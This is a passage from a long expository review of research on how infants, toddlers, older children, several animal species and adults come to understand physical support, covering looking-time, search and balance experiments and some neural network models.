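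Bogartz and colleagues suggested that infants do not form rules but store something like videotapes of events, and look longer when a new event matches none of them. Baillargeon objects that infants also look longer at some ordinary events. For instance, when a short strip joined two screens at the top, 2.5-month-olds looked longer if a cylinder passing behind the screens appeared in the gap between them. They seem to have taken the joined screens for a single one that ought to hide whatever was behind it. A critic could reply that such young infants have too few tapes to match even an ordinary event. But a second group, who saw the cylinder fail to appear in the gap, looked longer when the screens were separate. Stored tapes do not easily explain why a thin strip changes which outcome seems odd, but a rule about what screens hide predicts it.

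### What might be there from birth?

Margoni and colleagues point out that looking times can show what infants expect without showing how they came to expect it. Elizabeth Spelke has argued that infants are born with a few core principles about objects, including continuity (objects exist and move without gaps in time or space) and solidity (two objects cannot occupy the same place at once). *Expectancy violations promote learning in young children* (Stahl and Feigenson, 2017) summarises the case for such core knowledge, parts of which researchers have found in newborns, in different human cultures, in other species and in newborn animals raised under controlled conditions.

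The case for innate knowledge is much weaker for support than for continuity. Baillargeon asks what infants could observe in their first two months that would teach them that objects continue to exist. Objects never stop existing, so infants have no contrast to learn from, yet at 2.5 months they already react to some violations of continuity. Either the principle is innate or infants can also learn without contrasts. For support, infants do have a contrast to learn from, because objects on tables stay put and objects in midair fall. The youngest infants in Baillargeon's support experiments were 3 months old, so they had already had three months to observe this.

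Alan Leslie proposed a different innate starting point, a primitive notion of force that moving objects carry and pass on when they touch something. Baillargeon finds this plausible for collisions but thinks it unclear whether infants understand support in terms of forces. Their early mistakes give some reason for doubt, because an infant who accepts that a box can stay up against the side of a platform does not seem to be thinking about what pushes up against the box's weight.

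An account based on innate principles must also explain infants' many failures. From about 3.5 months, infants expect a tall object to remain partly visible behind a short screen, but they do not expect this inside a short container until about 7.5 months, or under a short cover until about 12 months. In each case, the object is too tall for the space that seems to hide it, so an infant with a working principle of solidity or continuity should notice. Baillargeon argues that infants can apply a principle only to information they have taken in, and that they do not take in an object's height until they have learned that height matters for that kind of event.

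Baillargeon and Su-hua Wang tested this idea with 8-month-olds. Before each covering event, the infants saw the cover slide in front of the object, a situation in which they already attend to height. They then looked longer when the short cover hid all of the tall object, about four months before infants usually do. Infants who had only seen the cover slide forward beside the object did not look longer.

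The teaching experiments may have worked the same way, by getting infants to look at the whole box and not just its base. If so, the infants already knew about weight and only needed a reminder to use it. But the reversed training should have drawn just as much attention to the whole box, and it did not help. The infants may also have learned something about the outcomes, unless the reversed events confused them.

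Infants might instead run a rough version of the physical simulation that Hamrick and colleagues proposed for adults, starting early and getting better at it. But even a crude simulator with the right shapes and weights would predict that the L-shaped box tips over and that a box placed against the side of a platform falls. It would also treat a screen, a container and a cover alike, since the same geometry applies to all of them. Separate rules that infants learn one at a time explain the uneven progress more naturally. A defender of simulation could still say that the simulator works properly but is given a poor description of the scene, one that leaves out the box's height. The support displays in Baillargeon's sequence cannot rule that out, because both accounts then predict the same looking times.

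Baillargeon favours weak innate principles and a great deal of learning, and more recent work often starts from a similar view. *Infants infer and predict coherent event interactions*, which models cognitive development, describes core knowledge as a set of building blocks and says that infants' pictures of the world start sparse and grow richer with experience. Most of the detail in the sequence of infants' expectations about physical support seems to come from learning.

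### Do infants act on what they expect?

If infants really have these rules, they should use them when they reach for things. Hespos and Baillargeon (2008), in *Young infants' actions reveal their developing knowledge of support variables*, tested whether infants' reaching shows the same two steps that earlier experiments had found in their looking. At both 5.5 and 6.5 months, infants were more likely to reach for a toy on top of a surface than for one against its side. Only the 6.5-month-olds preferred a toy with its whole base on the surface to one with 15% of its base on it.

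Infants may prefer the well-supported toy because they suspect that a toy that ought to fall, but doesn't, is stuck to something and hard to pick up. The ages at which they show this preference match those from looking time. The match is valuable because reaching does not share the main weaknesses of looking time. An infant who found the badly supported toy more eye-catching would presumably reach for it more often, but these infants reached for it less.

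Older infants also investigate objects that have behaved impossibly. Stahl and Feigenson (2015), in *Observing the unexpected enhances infants' learning and exploration*, tested 110 infants of 11 months in four experiments. In the last experiment, infants dropped objects that had floated and banged objects that had passed through a wall, but only 20 of the infants in it saw a support event. Ten watched a toy, such as a car, slide off the edge of a surface without falling, and the other ten watched it slide along the surface and stay on it. All had 10 seconds to look at the outcome, then a minute to play with the same toy and a new one.

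Infants who had seen a violation of support or solidity preferred to explore the toy involved over a new one, while those who had seen an ordinary event explored both equally. Infants who had seen the toy appear to float also dropped it more, relative to banging it, than those who had seen it stay on the surface. This difference alone narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056, against the usual threshold of 0.05). The broader pattern, in which infants responded differently to the two kinds of violation, was much clearer (p = 0.004), and it disappeared when the researchers looked at how infants handled the new toy. There is therefore good evidence that infants' actions depended on what they had seen, but weaker evidence about support alone.

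Stahl and Feigenson think the infants were testing hypotheses, as someone might drop a floating toy to find out whether it really floats. Perez and Feigenson (2022) provide some support for this. Infants explored a toy that seemed to have passed through a wall, but lost their special interest in it after seeing an explanation for how it got through. If they had merely been excited, the explanation should not have had this effect. Still, an infant who drops a floating toy may only want to make it float again, which would take curiosity about the event but no hypothesis about its cause.

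The other three experiments in the 2015 study bear on Baillargeon's idea that infants learn when their expectations fail. After an object had passed through a wall or turned up in the wrong place, the experimenter moved it up and down while it appeared to make a sound, such as a squeak. Infants learned to connect the sound with the object. They did not learn this after ordinary events, although they had looked at the objects for just as long, nor did they learn the sound of a different object introduced after the violation. The experiments show that a surprise makes infants better at learning about the object that caused it, which is a first step towards finding a new rule. However, none of the three used a support event, and the sounds did not explain how the violations happened.

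## Why do toddlers fail tasks that infants seem to pass?

At 6.5 months, infants would rather reach for a toy that sits fully on a surface than for one that barely rests on it. But in *Predicting the Outcomes of Physical Events* (Hood, Carey and Prasada, 2000), two-year-olds searched for a toy where its shelf used to be, after the shelf was taken away and the toy fell behind a screen. The infants' preference suggests that two-year-olds should have expected the toy to fall.

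Hood and colleagues tested 153 two-year-olds on tasks adapted from experiments by Spelke and colleagues. In one of those experiments, 4-month-olds looked longer when a screen was removed to reveal an object beneath a shelf that should have stopped it. Hood and colleagues expected the two-year-olds to do well and had planned to test younger children next.

### Searching behind a screen

In the first experiment, the experimenter dropped a ball behind a screen three times, removing the screen each time to show the ball on the floor of a small stage. The experimenter then added a shelf, put one cup on it and another directly below, replaced the screen and dropped the ball again. The ball could only have landed in the upper cup, but just 12 of 30 two-year-olds tried that cup first. They did worse than another group, who saw no ball fall and could only guess. In that group, 25 of 30 chose the upper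 cup, probably because it was easier to reach.

When a third group saw the ball land on the shelf during the three demonstrations, 80% chose the upper cup, so the toddlers did not simply believe that everything falls to the bottom. Among children aged about two and a half, 14 of 15 got the original task right.

The second experiment also tested support. It removed the cups, in case they had confused the children, and used a beanbag frog that fell behind a column with an upper and a lower window. The shelf stuck out from both sides of the column, so the children could see whether it was there. Twelve children saw the frog land on the shelf three times. The experimenter then tapped the shelf, took it out, leaned it against the wall and dropped the frog again. All 12 searched at the upper window, where nothing could have held the frog up. Another 15 children first saw the frog land on the floor,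 then watched the experimenter put the shelf in. Twelve of them searched at the lower window, as if the frog had gone through the shelf.

The two groups made opposite mistakes, but both searched where they had seen the frog before. Psychologists call this perseveration, which means repeating a response that is no longer right. A child may do this even while knowing that frogs do not float.

To test whether perseveration explained the failures, Hood and colleagues ran a version without the repeated demonstrations. Twenty two-year-olds each saw four drops, two with the shelf and two without, and found out after each one where the frog had landed. They chose correctly only 45% of the time and did not improve. Perseveration therefore cannot be the whole explanation, although the children may have kept guessing because they had just done a task in which they had to guess which window hid the frog.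 A study by Neil Berthier and colleagues had no guessing trials and no demonstrations. Children watched a ball roll down a ramp behind four doors, with a barrier behind one of them, and did not reliably open the right door until they were three.

Hood and colleagues conclude that knowledge of solidity and support begins to guide children's searches between the ages of two and two and a half. Their evidence is stronger for solidity than for support, because the older children took only the tests in which a shelf or wall blocked an object's path.

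### What does searching demand that looking does not?

Looking-time experiments may be more sensitive. They usually compare how long the same infant looks at two events, whereas a child who searches once is either right or wrong. In another of Hood and colleagues' experiments, 16 two-year-olds pointed to where a rolling toy had stopped behind a curtain, on two trials with a wall in its path and two without. Ten pointed to the near side of the wall's position more often when the wall was there, three did so less often and three showed no difference. This result fell just short of statistical significance, so a more sensitive measure may explain a little of the gap between infants and toddlers. But the same comparison in the four-drop experiment went in the opposite direction, with three children responding more appropriately to the shelf and eight less so.

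Hood and colleagues prefer the explanation that toddlers fail because searching requires prediction. An infant in a looking-time experiment sees the outcome and only has to notice that it does not fit what came before. A toddler who searches has to predict the outcome without seeing it, by noticing that the shelf matters and imagining where the frog will stop. Hood and colleagues cite a study in which young children thought an object looked silly if it shot off a cliff and dropped straight down, but when asked beforehand where it would land, children chose the spot straight below the edge.

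In *Looking and search measures of object knowledge in preschool children*, Hood, Cole-Davies and Dias gave the same children a looking task and a search task. A ball rolled behind a screen, and the top of a solid wall showed above the screen. Children aged two and a half and children aged three both looked longer at impossible outcomes than at possible ones. When they had to find the ball, most three-year-olds succeeded, but significantly fewer of the younger children did. Toddlers therefore do not lose whatever makes infants look longer. The gap between looking and searching appeared in the same children at the same age, so it cannot come only from comparing different children in different laboratories.

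This result fits several explanations besides prediction. Yuko Munakata and colleagues had proposed that reaching for a hidden object takes a stronger memory of it than looking does. On that view, two-year-olds have the right idea about where the toy is, but it is too weak to guide their reaching. Others think looking draws on perceptual or implicit knowledge, while searching draws on knowledge available for deliberate use. Hood and colleagues object that researchers cannot agree on how to distinguish the two. They also argue that even a purely perceptual system should estimate where the object is, and that such an estimate would be of little use if it could not guide a search.

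Haddad and colleagues (2008) looked for separate kinds of knowledge by giving children conflicting clues. Children could watch a ball through a transparent screen until it disappeared behind a door, and could see a wall sticking up above one of the doors. When the ball disappeared at the wall, children tended to follow it there and choose that door. On other trials the ball seemed to pass through the wall or stopped before reaching it, and children's eye movements and mistakes differed between these two cases. Haddad and colleagues take this as support for two systems, one that tracks where objects go and one that deals with what happens when they touch. But a single system that weighs both clues could also produce different errors when the clues conflict.

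Infants' reaching and looking change at about the same ages, so the problem cannot be action in general. Hood's two-year-olds had to infer where an unseen object had gone, while infants in the reaching experiment only had to pick a toy that was in plain sight and already at rest. That difference probably matters more than whether the child responds with the eyes or the hands.

### Which of two blocks will fall?

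Most of these search tasks test solidity. The best comparison for support comes from two studies led by Horst Krist. In Krist, Atlas and colleagues (2018), *Development of basic intuitions about physical support during early childhood*, 386 children aged two to six watched films in which two identical blocks came down onto a platform and were released at the same moment. In the critical films, both blocks stayed in place, though only one had enough of its base on the platform to keep it from falling. Even the two-year-olds tended to look longer at the block that should have fallen, and their eye movements suggested that they had expected it to fall.

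If so, the claim that two-year-olds cannot predict is too strong. They can apparently predict a fall when both blocks are in view, even if they cannot work out where a hidden object has landed. But a block hanging over an edge may attract a child's attention whether or not the child expects it to fall.

Krist, Krüger and Buttelmann (2020), in *Which object is about to fall?*, turned the same problem into a search task. They showed 105 children, aged two to five, a pair of identical blocks at either side of a raised platform, with only one properly supported. One block then fell, out of sight, into one of two chutes beside the platform, and the child had to fetch it. Children reliably chose the right chute from age three if the blocks were symmetrical, but only from age four if they were not. Two-year-olds therefore show some knowledge of support in where they look, but do not use it when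 they search, even though they no longer have to reason about a shelf that comes and goes. They may fail because they still have to connect a block with a chute and remember the connection.

Krist, Krüger and Buttelmann conclude that children cannot act on their intuitions about support any earlier than they can use them to make verbal predictions. This fits the results of search tasks, but it is too broad to cover all actions, given what 6.5-month-olds reach for.

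### Do infants know less than their looking suggests?

If infants look longer at some events only because they like the sight of them, toddlers may not know less than infants do. In *Eye tracking provides no evidence that young infants understand path obstruction*, Bremner, Slater and colleagues (2021) followed the gaze of 47 four-month-olds as an object moved along a partly hidden path, and found no sign that the infants understood that an obstacle would block it. This weakens the case for early knowledge of solidity, on which Hood's comparison largely rests. It matters less for knowledge of support, where infants' reaching backs up the looking times.

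Toddlers' responses to lopsided boxes are harder to reconcile with the infant findings on support. In Baillargeon's experiments with L-shaped boxes, infants seem to take a box's shape into account by 12.5 months. Yet Krist, Atlas and colleagues found that two-year-olds did not reliably take the distribution of weight into account, and that even older preschoolers did much worse with asymmetrical blocks than with symmetrical ones. Like the infant experiments, their study measured looking, so the demands of searching cannot explain this failure.

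Infants' success with the L-shaped box more likely reflects a fragile rule that works in a simple display and takes years to become dependable than a firm understanding. Baillargeon's infants saw one box at a time, already at rest, while Krist's children had to watch two blocks at once as they came down. But a child who had firmly understood since the age of one that the heavy side matters should be able to cope with that difference. With ordinary boxes, however, two-year-olds' looking matches infants', and they have trouble when they have to search.

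### When children balance everything in the middle

Children still have trouble with lopsided objects well past the preschool years, and at one point the trouble seems to get worse. In *If you want to get ahead, get a theory* (1974), Karmiloff-Smith and Inhelder asked children aged about four and a half to nine and a half to balance blocks across a metal bar one centimetre wide. Some blocks had their weight spread evenly, while others had an extra piece visibly glued to one end or metal hidden inside one end.

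Bonawitz, van Schijndel and colleagues (2012), in *Children balance theories and evidence in exploration, explanation, and learning*, summarise how children of different ages balanced even and uneven blocks. Children under six used trial and error, and after a few attempts did equally well with both kinds. At around six, children tried to balance every block at its geometric centre. This worked at once for even blocks, but they kept returning to the middle of the uneven ones and could take longer to balance them than younger children did. At seven or eight, they began to allow for the weight.

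The six-year-olds failed because they had worked out a rule that objects balance at their centre. The rule is right for most objects, but relying on it kept them from noticing what they could have felt with their hands. The L-shaped box described earlier balances on the bar 1.25 units from its short end. A child who follows the centre rule rests it at its middle, 1 unit along, and it tips towards the tall end.

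Infants' rules would not help with this task. Almost all of the box is unsupported wherever the child places it on the bar, so a rule that requires at least half of the base, or most of the box, to be over the support would predict that it always falls. Bonawitz and colleagues similarly argue that the infant findings do not conflict with the 1974 results, since infants never had to compare the two sides of a balance point. They add that infants failed the only experiment they knew of with asymmetrical objects, which used triangles. They overlook the L-shaped boxes, but this does not undermine their main argument.

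Karmiloff-Smith and Inhelder also watched five children aged 18 to 39 months play with the blocks. These toddlers put a block on the bar at any point, let go and tried again. The three oldest began to press down hard above the bar before letting go, but did not move the block to a better place. The same children adjusted wooden cubes when they built towers, though. Karmiloff-Smith and Inhelder suggest that with cubes they were only lining up flat surfaces, which doesn't require finding a balance point. So a toddler who builds a tower may know very little about why it stands.

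### How children revise these beliefs

Bonawitz and colleagues tested whether six- and seven-year-olds are drawn to events that contradict their own rule for how blocks balance, much as infants look longer at impossible events. The researchers first sorted 60 children by where each child tried to balance uneven blocks, catching each block so that the child never saw the result. Thirty-two used the geometric centre and 28 allowed for weight. The experimenter then used a hidden magnet to balance an uneven block at either its middle or its centre of mass, and left the child for a minute with the block and a new toy.

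When the block balanced at its centre of mass, children who believed that blocks balance at their middle played with it for 33 seconds on average and with the new toy for 15. Children who took weight into account played longer with the block when it balanced at its middle. Neither group preferred the block when it behaved as they expected. The same display interested one group and not the other, which is unusually good evidence that surprise depends on what children believe and not on how the display looks.

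Surprise did not always change the children's minds. Eight of the children who believed that blocks balance at their middle saw the block balance at its centre of mass but could attribute this to the magnet, and none of them changed where they placed the next block. In a later experiment without a magnet at the balance point, 10 of 16 children with the same belief switched to the centre of mass. So six-year-olds can learn the right rule in a few minutes if nothing else seems to explain what they have seen.

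Younger children may understand more about balance than the block task suggests. In *Prompting Children's Belief Revision About Balance Through Primary and Secondary Sources of Evidence*, Larsen, Venkadasalam and Ganea (2020) point out that five-year-olds appear to have no theory when they balance a single block, yet use weight when they predict whether a scale will tip. They asked 102 five-year-olds to place pairs of objects on a beam, some equal in weight and some not. Some children consistently used one rule for equal pairs and another for unequal pairs, but only one of the two rules was correct. A test with a single block cannot reveal this partial understanding. The children then learned equally well from a hands-on activity and from a picture book, both of which explained why the heavier object has to go nearer the middle.

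The wording of a question can also change what children seem to know. In *Spatial language and intuitive physics in children and adults*, Elgamal, Pasquinelli and colleagues (2025) showed 42 four-year-olds and 120 adults films of a puppet holding an L-shaped object against a table. They asked half of the participants whether the object was "on" the table, and the rest whether it would fall if the puppet let go. With the L in its usual orientation, most children and adults said it was "on" the table even when only a tenth of it was over the surface, whereas answers about falling followed the physics fairly closely. With the L reversed, it would have fallen in four of the five positions, but both age groups were more likely to say it would stay the more of it was over the table. Adults, too, seem to judge partly by the amount of contact, even when it is misleading.

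### Towers, and models of how the skill develops

Researchers have studied children far more with single blocks than with towers. Patel's *Intuitive Physics Skills and the Home Learning Environment in 4- to 8-Year-Olds* describes a student project at the University of Massachusetts Amherst that asks children to predict whether block towers will collapse. The children also judge weights, predict collisions on a ramp and rotate shapes in their minds, and their parents report how often the children play with blocks and puzzles. The rotation task should help separate knowledge of physics from general skill with shapes, which playing with blocks might also improve.

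Several groups have trained neural networks on support or balance to test whether they learn in the same order as children. *Stochastic Gradient Descent Captures How Children Learn About Physics* (2022) used a game engine to make 100,000 films of one block placed on, against or away from another, and compared a network's progress with Baillargeon's four steps. Stochastic gradient descent, which the title presents as a good match for children's learning, is the standard way of training a network, by adjusting it slightly after each small batch of examples.

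*The Acquisition of Physical Knowledge in Generative Neural Networks* (2023) found that a network did not learn the rules of support in the order infants do. It learned all four rules at roughly the same rate, and it ended training better at the rule about a block's shape, which infants learn last, than at two of the others. Making the model more complex in steps did not reproduce infants' order either. In *Modeling the development of intuitive mechanics*, Li, Jing and colleagues (2024) report a similar preliminary result for balancing, where networks designed for images learned the task but did not necessarily pass through children's stages.

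The mismatch may come from the networks' training data. Infants seldom see lopsided objects half off a shelf, which gives them a reason to learn about such objects last. That reason doesn't apply to a network trained on lopsided blocks as often as any other kind.

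## Do other animals respond to impossible support?

Rooks (members of the crow family), chimpanzees and Japanese monkeys have all looked longer at some objects that stay up when they should fall. The boldest claim is about rooks. In *Rooks perceive support relations similar to six-month-old babies*, Bird and Emery (2009) found that seven rooks responded to the three things infants learn about support by about 6.5 months: a box has to touch the platform, the platform has to be underneath it, and enough of the box has to rest on it.

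### Seven rooks at a peephole

The hand-raised rooks were four years old. Each one sat alone on a perch and could see a screen half a metre away through a hole 2 cm wide. The screen showed still photographs of an object and a platform. Bird and Emery had digitally moved the object so that two of the four photographs in each experiment showed it properly supported and the other two showed it badly supported or unsupported. Each photograph stayed up for 60 seconds after the bird first looked at it, and every bird saw each photograph four times. The person who later timed the looks from video did not know which photograph the bird was seeing.

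In the first three experiments, the object was the plastic capsule from inside a chocolate egg. The rooks had often handled these capsules on a wooden platform. The fourth experiment used a bottle cork and a metal platform, neither of which they had seen before.

The rooks looked longer at the impossible photographs in all four experiments. The table gives each comparison's p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the rooks had no preference.

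| Possible and impossible photographs | Objects | Average length of a look | Total looking time | First look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the platform, or not touching it | Familiar | 0.006 | 0.046 | below 0.001 |
| On top of the platform, or against its side | Familiar | 0.006 | 0.019 | 0.013 |
| Over two thirds of the base on the platform, or under one third | Familiar | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.118 |
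| On the platform, or not touching it | New | below 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.009 |

In the third experiment, the rooks' first looks did not differ reliably between the possible and impossible photographs, but the birds returned to the impossible ones more often (p = 0.001). Bird and Emery suggest that the difference between those photographs was subtle, so the rooks may have needed more than one look to notice it.

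The p-values make the evidence look broader than it is. The same seven rooks, which lived together, provided all 112 viewings in each experiment, so the results are better evidence about these birds than about rooks in general.

The cork experiment tested whether the rooks merely preferred unfamiliar sights. They had seen many capsules on platforms, so they might have looked longer at a capsule in midair out of boredom with the usual arrangement. They had no such familiarity with corks on metal platforms, yet they still looked longer at the floating cork. Bird and Emery acknowledge that the position itself may have been new to the birds, whatever the object. Rooks see small objects lying on surfaces far more often than hanging beside them.

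The cork experiment also repeated only the first comparison, between contact and no contact, which infants respond to at 3 months. The two comparisons that would show rooks responding like six-month-olds used only capsules and wooden platforms, so boredom with a familiar arrangement could still explain those results.

Needham and Baillargeon had dealt with a similar problem in infants by showing them a hand still holding a box in midair. The rooks saw no photograph in which something visibly held the capsule up.

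### Young jays and a piece of string

Davidson, Miller and colleagues (2017) came closer to such a control in *The development of support intuitions and object causality in juvenile Eurasian jays*. They showed 15 hand-reared jays, another species in the crow family, photographs of a piece of cheese on or near a box. At three months, the jays looked at all the photographs for about the same length of time. At six months, they saw new versions with a string either running up from the cheese or dangling below it. Only the string above could be holding the cheese up. Both versions contained the same things, so a bird that only liked the look of floating cheese should have been equally interested in both.

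Before this test, seven of the jays had taken grapes that hung from strings, and the other eight had taken fruit held to a board by a hidden nail. The nail group responded as birds that understood support should. They looked longer at cheese with no support (p = 0.045) or too little support (p = 0.043) when the string was below it, but not when the string was above it.

The birds that knew about string did almost the reverse. They looked longer at floating cheese with the string above it (p = 0.046), and they also tended to look longer at cheese with too little support, though not significantly (p = 0.058). Davidson and colleagues think these birds were expecting food, because the experimenters had put worms on the hanging fruit to tempt the many jays that were afraid of the string. The explanation is reasonable, but the researchers reached it after seeing the result. It shows how easily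 a reward can produce a long look that has nothing to do with physics.

Even the nail group's result is fragile. In each group, Davidson and colleagues compared six photographs with a control, and the two significant p-values were just below 0.05. The control always had the string above the cheese, so the photographs with the string below differed from it in two ways. But the string's position cannot fully explain the result, because the birds did not look longer at cheese stuck to the side of the box with the string below.

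Neither group responded to cheese stuck to the side of the box. The nail group might have suspected a hidden nail, but the string group had no such experience with nails. If the nail group's result is genuine, the jays responded to the amount of contact before the type, whereas infants learn about the type first. The jays were still young, so they might have learned about the type later, as the adult rooks seem to have done.

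The same jays also watched films of a rake moving a piece of cheese. At nine months they looked longer when the cheese moved without touching the rake, but only if it was outside the rake's frame. At three months they had looked less at that film than at the one with contact. These films test expectations about pushing, so they provide little evidence about support.

### Apes, monkeys and dogs

Chimpanzees and monkeys also don't seem surprised when an object stays up against the side of its support. Cacchione and Krist (2004), in *Recognizing impossible object relations*, showed untrained chimpanzees short films of one possible and one impossible event in each of three experiments. The chimpanzees looked longer at the impossible event when the object had no contact or too little contact with its support, but not when it had the wrong type of contact. Murai, Tanaka and Sakagami (2011), in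 *Physical intuitions about support relations in monkeys (Macaca fuscata) and apes*, found the same pattern in another group of chimpanzees and in Japanese monkeys.

This agreement between two laboratories makes the primate pattern more secure than the rook result, but does not explain the pattern. Apes may have little reason to find side contact odd, because fruit, bark and other animals often stay attached to the side of a tree. Nobody seems to have tested this idea, and by itself it would not explain why rooks respond differently, since they see trees too.

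Bird and Emery conclude that rooks have a more comprehensive understanding of support than chimpanzees. That ranking is based on the chimpanzees' failure to look longer at one kind of event, and it compares one species' responses to films with the other's responses to photographs. A different task gives the opposite ranking. In 2012, Albiach-Serrano, Bugnyar and Call tested whether apes, crows and ravens would choose a strip with a reward resting on it. Apes succeeded with real strips but not with strips painted on a surface, which suggests that they relied on more than the strips' appearance. The birds performed similarly on both versions. The task involves pulling rather than falling, and the study included no rooks, but its results give no reason to place the crow family above apes.

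Dogs have shown no sign of expecting unsupported objects to fall. In *Expectancy violations about physical properties of animated objects in dogs*, Völter and Huber (2021) had 15 pet dogs watch an animated ball roll along a raised platform three times before each test. In the test, the platform had a gap, and the ball either fell in or continued through the air. The dogs' pupils were larger when the ball fell (p = 0.005). The dogs seem to have learned the ball's path and reacted when it changed.

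The measure was sensitive enough to detect other violations. In further experiments with 14 of the same dogs, pupils were larger when a ball vanished behind a pole too thin to hide it, and when one ball set another moving without touching it. But the ball in the support experiment rolled into view by itself, and infants accept that a self-moving box may stay in midair. Völter and Huber limit their conclusion to animated objects on a screen. *Searching high and low* (Espinosa, Tecwyn and Buchsbaum, 2021) misreads this study as evidence that dogs have expectations about support. *Dogs’ expectations about occlusion events* (Völter, Tomašić and colleagues, 2023) describes the evidence as suggesting that they do not.

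### What can researchers tell from an animal's gaze?

A bird's gaze is harder to judge than an infant's, because its eyes are on the sides of its head and it may turn one eye or both towards an object, depending on the object's distance. The peephole avoids this problem because the bird can see the screen only when it brings an eye to the hole. Davidson and colleagues counted a jay as looking if its eye was high enough and its head was tilted no more than 30 degrees. A second observer, who did not know which photographs the birds were seeing, timed a fifth of the recordings and agreed closely with the first.

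A peephole shows when a bird is looking but not which part of the picture it is looking at, so a rook studying the gap under the capsule would produce the same record as one studying a shadow on the platform. Völter and Huber used an eye tracker to follow the dogs' gaze across the screen while the dogs rested their heads on a chin rest. Recorded films also prevent an experimenter from accidentally giving the animal cues, as can happen in a live demonstration.

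Animals may not see pictures as people do. Birds such as chickens can detect flicker too fast for people to notice, so a film that looks smooth to the experimenter may not look smooth to a bird. Davidson and colleagues tested whether jays recognised objects on a screen that refreshed 120 times a second. After learning which of two real objects brought a reward, 10 of 12 jays chose the right one on the screen. This shows that most of the jays could recognise a pictured object, which they could do without expecting it to fall.

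Even perfect measurements of gaze would not explain why an animal looks longer. Silva, Ten Hope and Tucker (2014), in *Adult humans' understanding of support relations*, gave human adults a looking test with displays like those shown to chimpanzees, monkeys and rooks. In three experiments, the adults rated the impossible events as more interesting and more novel but did not look at them longer.

Adults know that a box in midair should fall. They may have known that pictures are easy to fake, or seen the problem at once and had no need to keep looking. In either case, a subject can know about support without looking longer at an impossible event. This weakens the claim that chimpanzees do not understand side contact, since it depends on their looking equally long at both events. It is less damaging to the rooks' positive result, because something must have made the rooks look longer. But if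 knowledge of support does not make adult humans look longer, it is harder to assume that it makes adult rooks do so. The human adults' ratings also show how hard it is to separate impossibility from novelty, as people who could tell the events were impossible also found them more novel.

### Monkeys that search in the wrong place

Rhesus monkeys make much the same mistake as two-year-old children when they search for a fallen object. In Hauser's *Searching for food in the wild* (2001), an experimenter put one box on a table and another on the ground below it, hid both behind a screen and dropped food from above. The food could only have landed in the upper box, but the monkeys consistently searched the lower one.

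Four more experiments ruled out simpler explanations. The monkeys had no general preference for lower boxes, did not avoid the upper one and understood that boxes can hold food. When both boxes stood on the ground and the food rolled towards them, the monkeys correctly searched the nearer box. Hauser concludes that they expected falling objects to go straight down, or at least to the lowest point. So they seem to strongly expect unsupported things to fall, and fail to allow for a surface that would stop them.

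How long the monkeys look suggests that they do take the surface into account. Espinosa and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment by Laurie Santos and Hauser in which rhesus monkeys watched food drop behind a screen. They looked longer when removing the screen revealed the food under a solid shelf than when it revealed the food on top. Cacchione and Burkart (2012), in *Dissociation between seeing and acting*, studied the same kind of mismatch between looking and searching in common marmosets, which also tend to search at the lowest point or directly below where something was dropped.

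Immaturity does not explain why adult monkeys make this mistake, even though children outgrow it. Kundey, De Los Reyes and colleagues (2009), in *Domesticated dogs' (Canis familiaris) use of the solidity principle*, point out that adult rhesus monkeys do well on tasks that require them to hold back a response or keep something in mind. Munakata proposed that searching for a hidden object needs a stronger memory of it than looking does. This fits the monkeys better, because some species might never develop a memory strong enough to guide a search. But the monkeys did find food that had rolled out of sight, so the proposal also has to explain why falling objects cause particular trouble.

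Great apes show no reliable tendency to search at the bottom, and in one study they chose correctly more often than chance within four or five trials. Dogs did well in Espinosa and colleagues' version when they could see part of the shelf and some of the treat's path. When the experimenters hid everything and varied whether the shelf was there, the dogs did no better than chance.

Bird and Emery argue that rooks, unlike these monkeys, can act on what they know. They cite a 2006 study in which rooks had to move food along a tube without letting it drop into a trap. Seven of eight rooks solved the task and still succeeded when the tube's appearance changed. Only one bird solved further versions that had no visual feature in common, and its success is the best evidence against the use of a learned visual cue.

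A poor choice on a trap task is also weak evidence that an animal does not understand falling. In 2005, Silva, Page and Silva gave similar problems to adult people. The people pushed the food with a stick from the far end of the tube even when the choice of end made no difference, and avoided holes that could not trap anything. Chimpanzees behave in similar ways, and researchers had taken this as evidence that they did not understand physics. The people presumably acted out of habit or caution.

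### Do rooks really match six-month-old infants?

The rooks told good support from bad in the same three ways as infants, but it is much less certain whether they had the same expectations. The infants in the main experiments saw a hand let go of the box, while the rooks saw a still photograph that showed no release. Bird and Emery note that infants under six months do not respond to still displays of support, so the rooks may have passed a harder version of the test. But without a release, it is also harder to say that the rooks expected the capsule to fall.

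Rooks regularly see other birds stay in the air with nothing underneath them, so they can't treat everything in midair as impossible. Bird and Emery suggest that a rook's judgment may depend on whether the object is alive or moving. The rooks had handled enough capsules to know that capsules do not fly. They had no such experience with the cork, yet they looked longer when it floated in midair. They may have assumed that an unfamiliar object cannot hold itself up, or they may have found its position unusual.

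The rooks also can't be matched to an infant age as precisely as the study's title suggests. The birds were adults with four years of experience, and nobody tested them as chicks to see whether they learned about contact before they learned about the amount of contact. Bird and Emery are more cautious in their discussion, where they put rooks level with infants of "at least" six months. They did not test lopsided objects, the last step in the infants' sequence, so adult rooks could be well ahead of six-month-olds.

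A useful next test would show rooks a capsule balanced on a narrow platform, which is physically possible but surprises 7.5-month-olds. If rooks also looked longer at it, they might share the infants' mistake or just find the position new. If they did not, their expectations would be more accurate than the infants', and a preference for unusual positions would be a less likely explanation for the original results.

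## How do adults judge whether a tower will fall?

Adults judge towers of ten blocks correctly only about two thirds of the time, and they are far more likely to expect a stable tower to fall than an unstable one to stand. In *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013) explain this with a more detailed version of the simulation account they had proposed two years earlier. They argue that people picture the tower slightly inaccurately, imagine what gravity would do to it, repeat this a few times and judge by the average. Other researchers think people can recognise an unstable tower by its look, without imagining any movement. Under both accounts, people should do well on clear cases and badly on close ones, so researchers have to compare the accounts by which mistakes people make and how they handle new questions.

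### How the simulation account works

Battaglia and colleagues built a computer model of how people judge whether a tower will fall. It starts from the true position of every block and adds a random shift to each, to represent a person's imprecise view of the scene. It can also add a small random push, since people may allow for a breeze or a bump. A physics program then calculates, in short time steps, how gravity, friction and collisions would move the blocks. The model repeats this with new random shifts and pushes. To estimate whether the tower will fall, it averages the share of blocks that fall in each run.

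Suppose a block 1 unit wide rests on a table with 0.4 units of its width past the edge. Its centre is 0.1 units inside the edge, so it stands. But suppose a person's estimate of its position has an error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 units. The block they imagine will fall whenever the outward error is more than 0.1 units, or half a standard deviation, which happens about 31% of the time.

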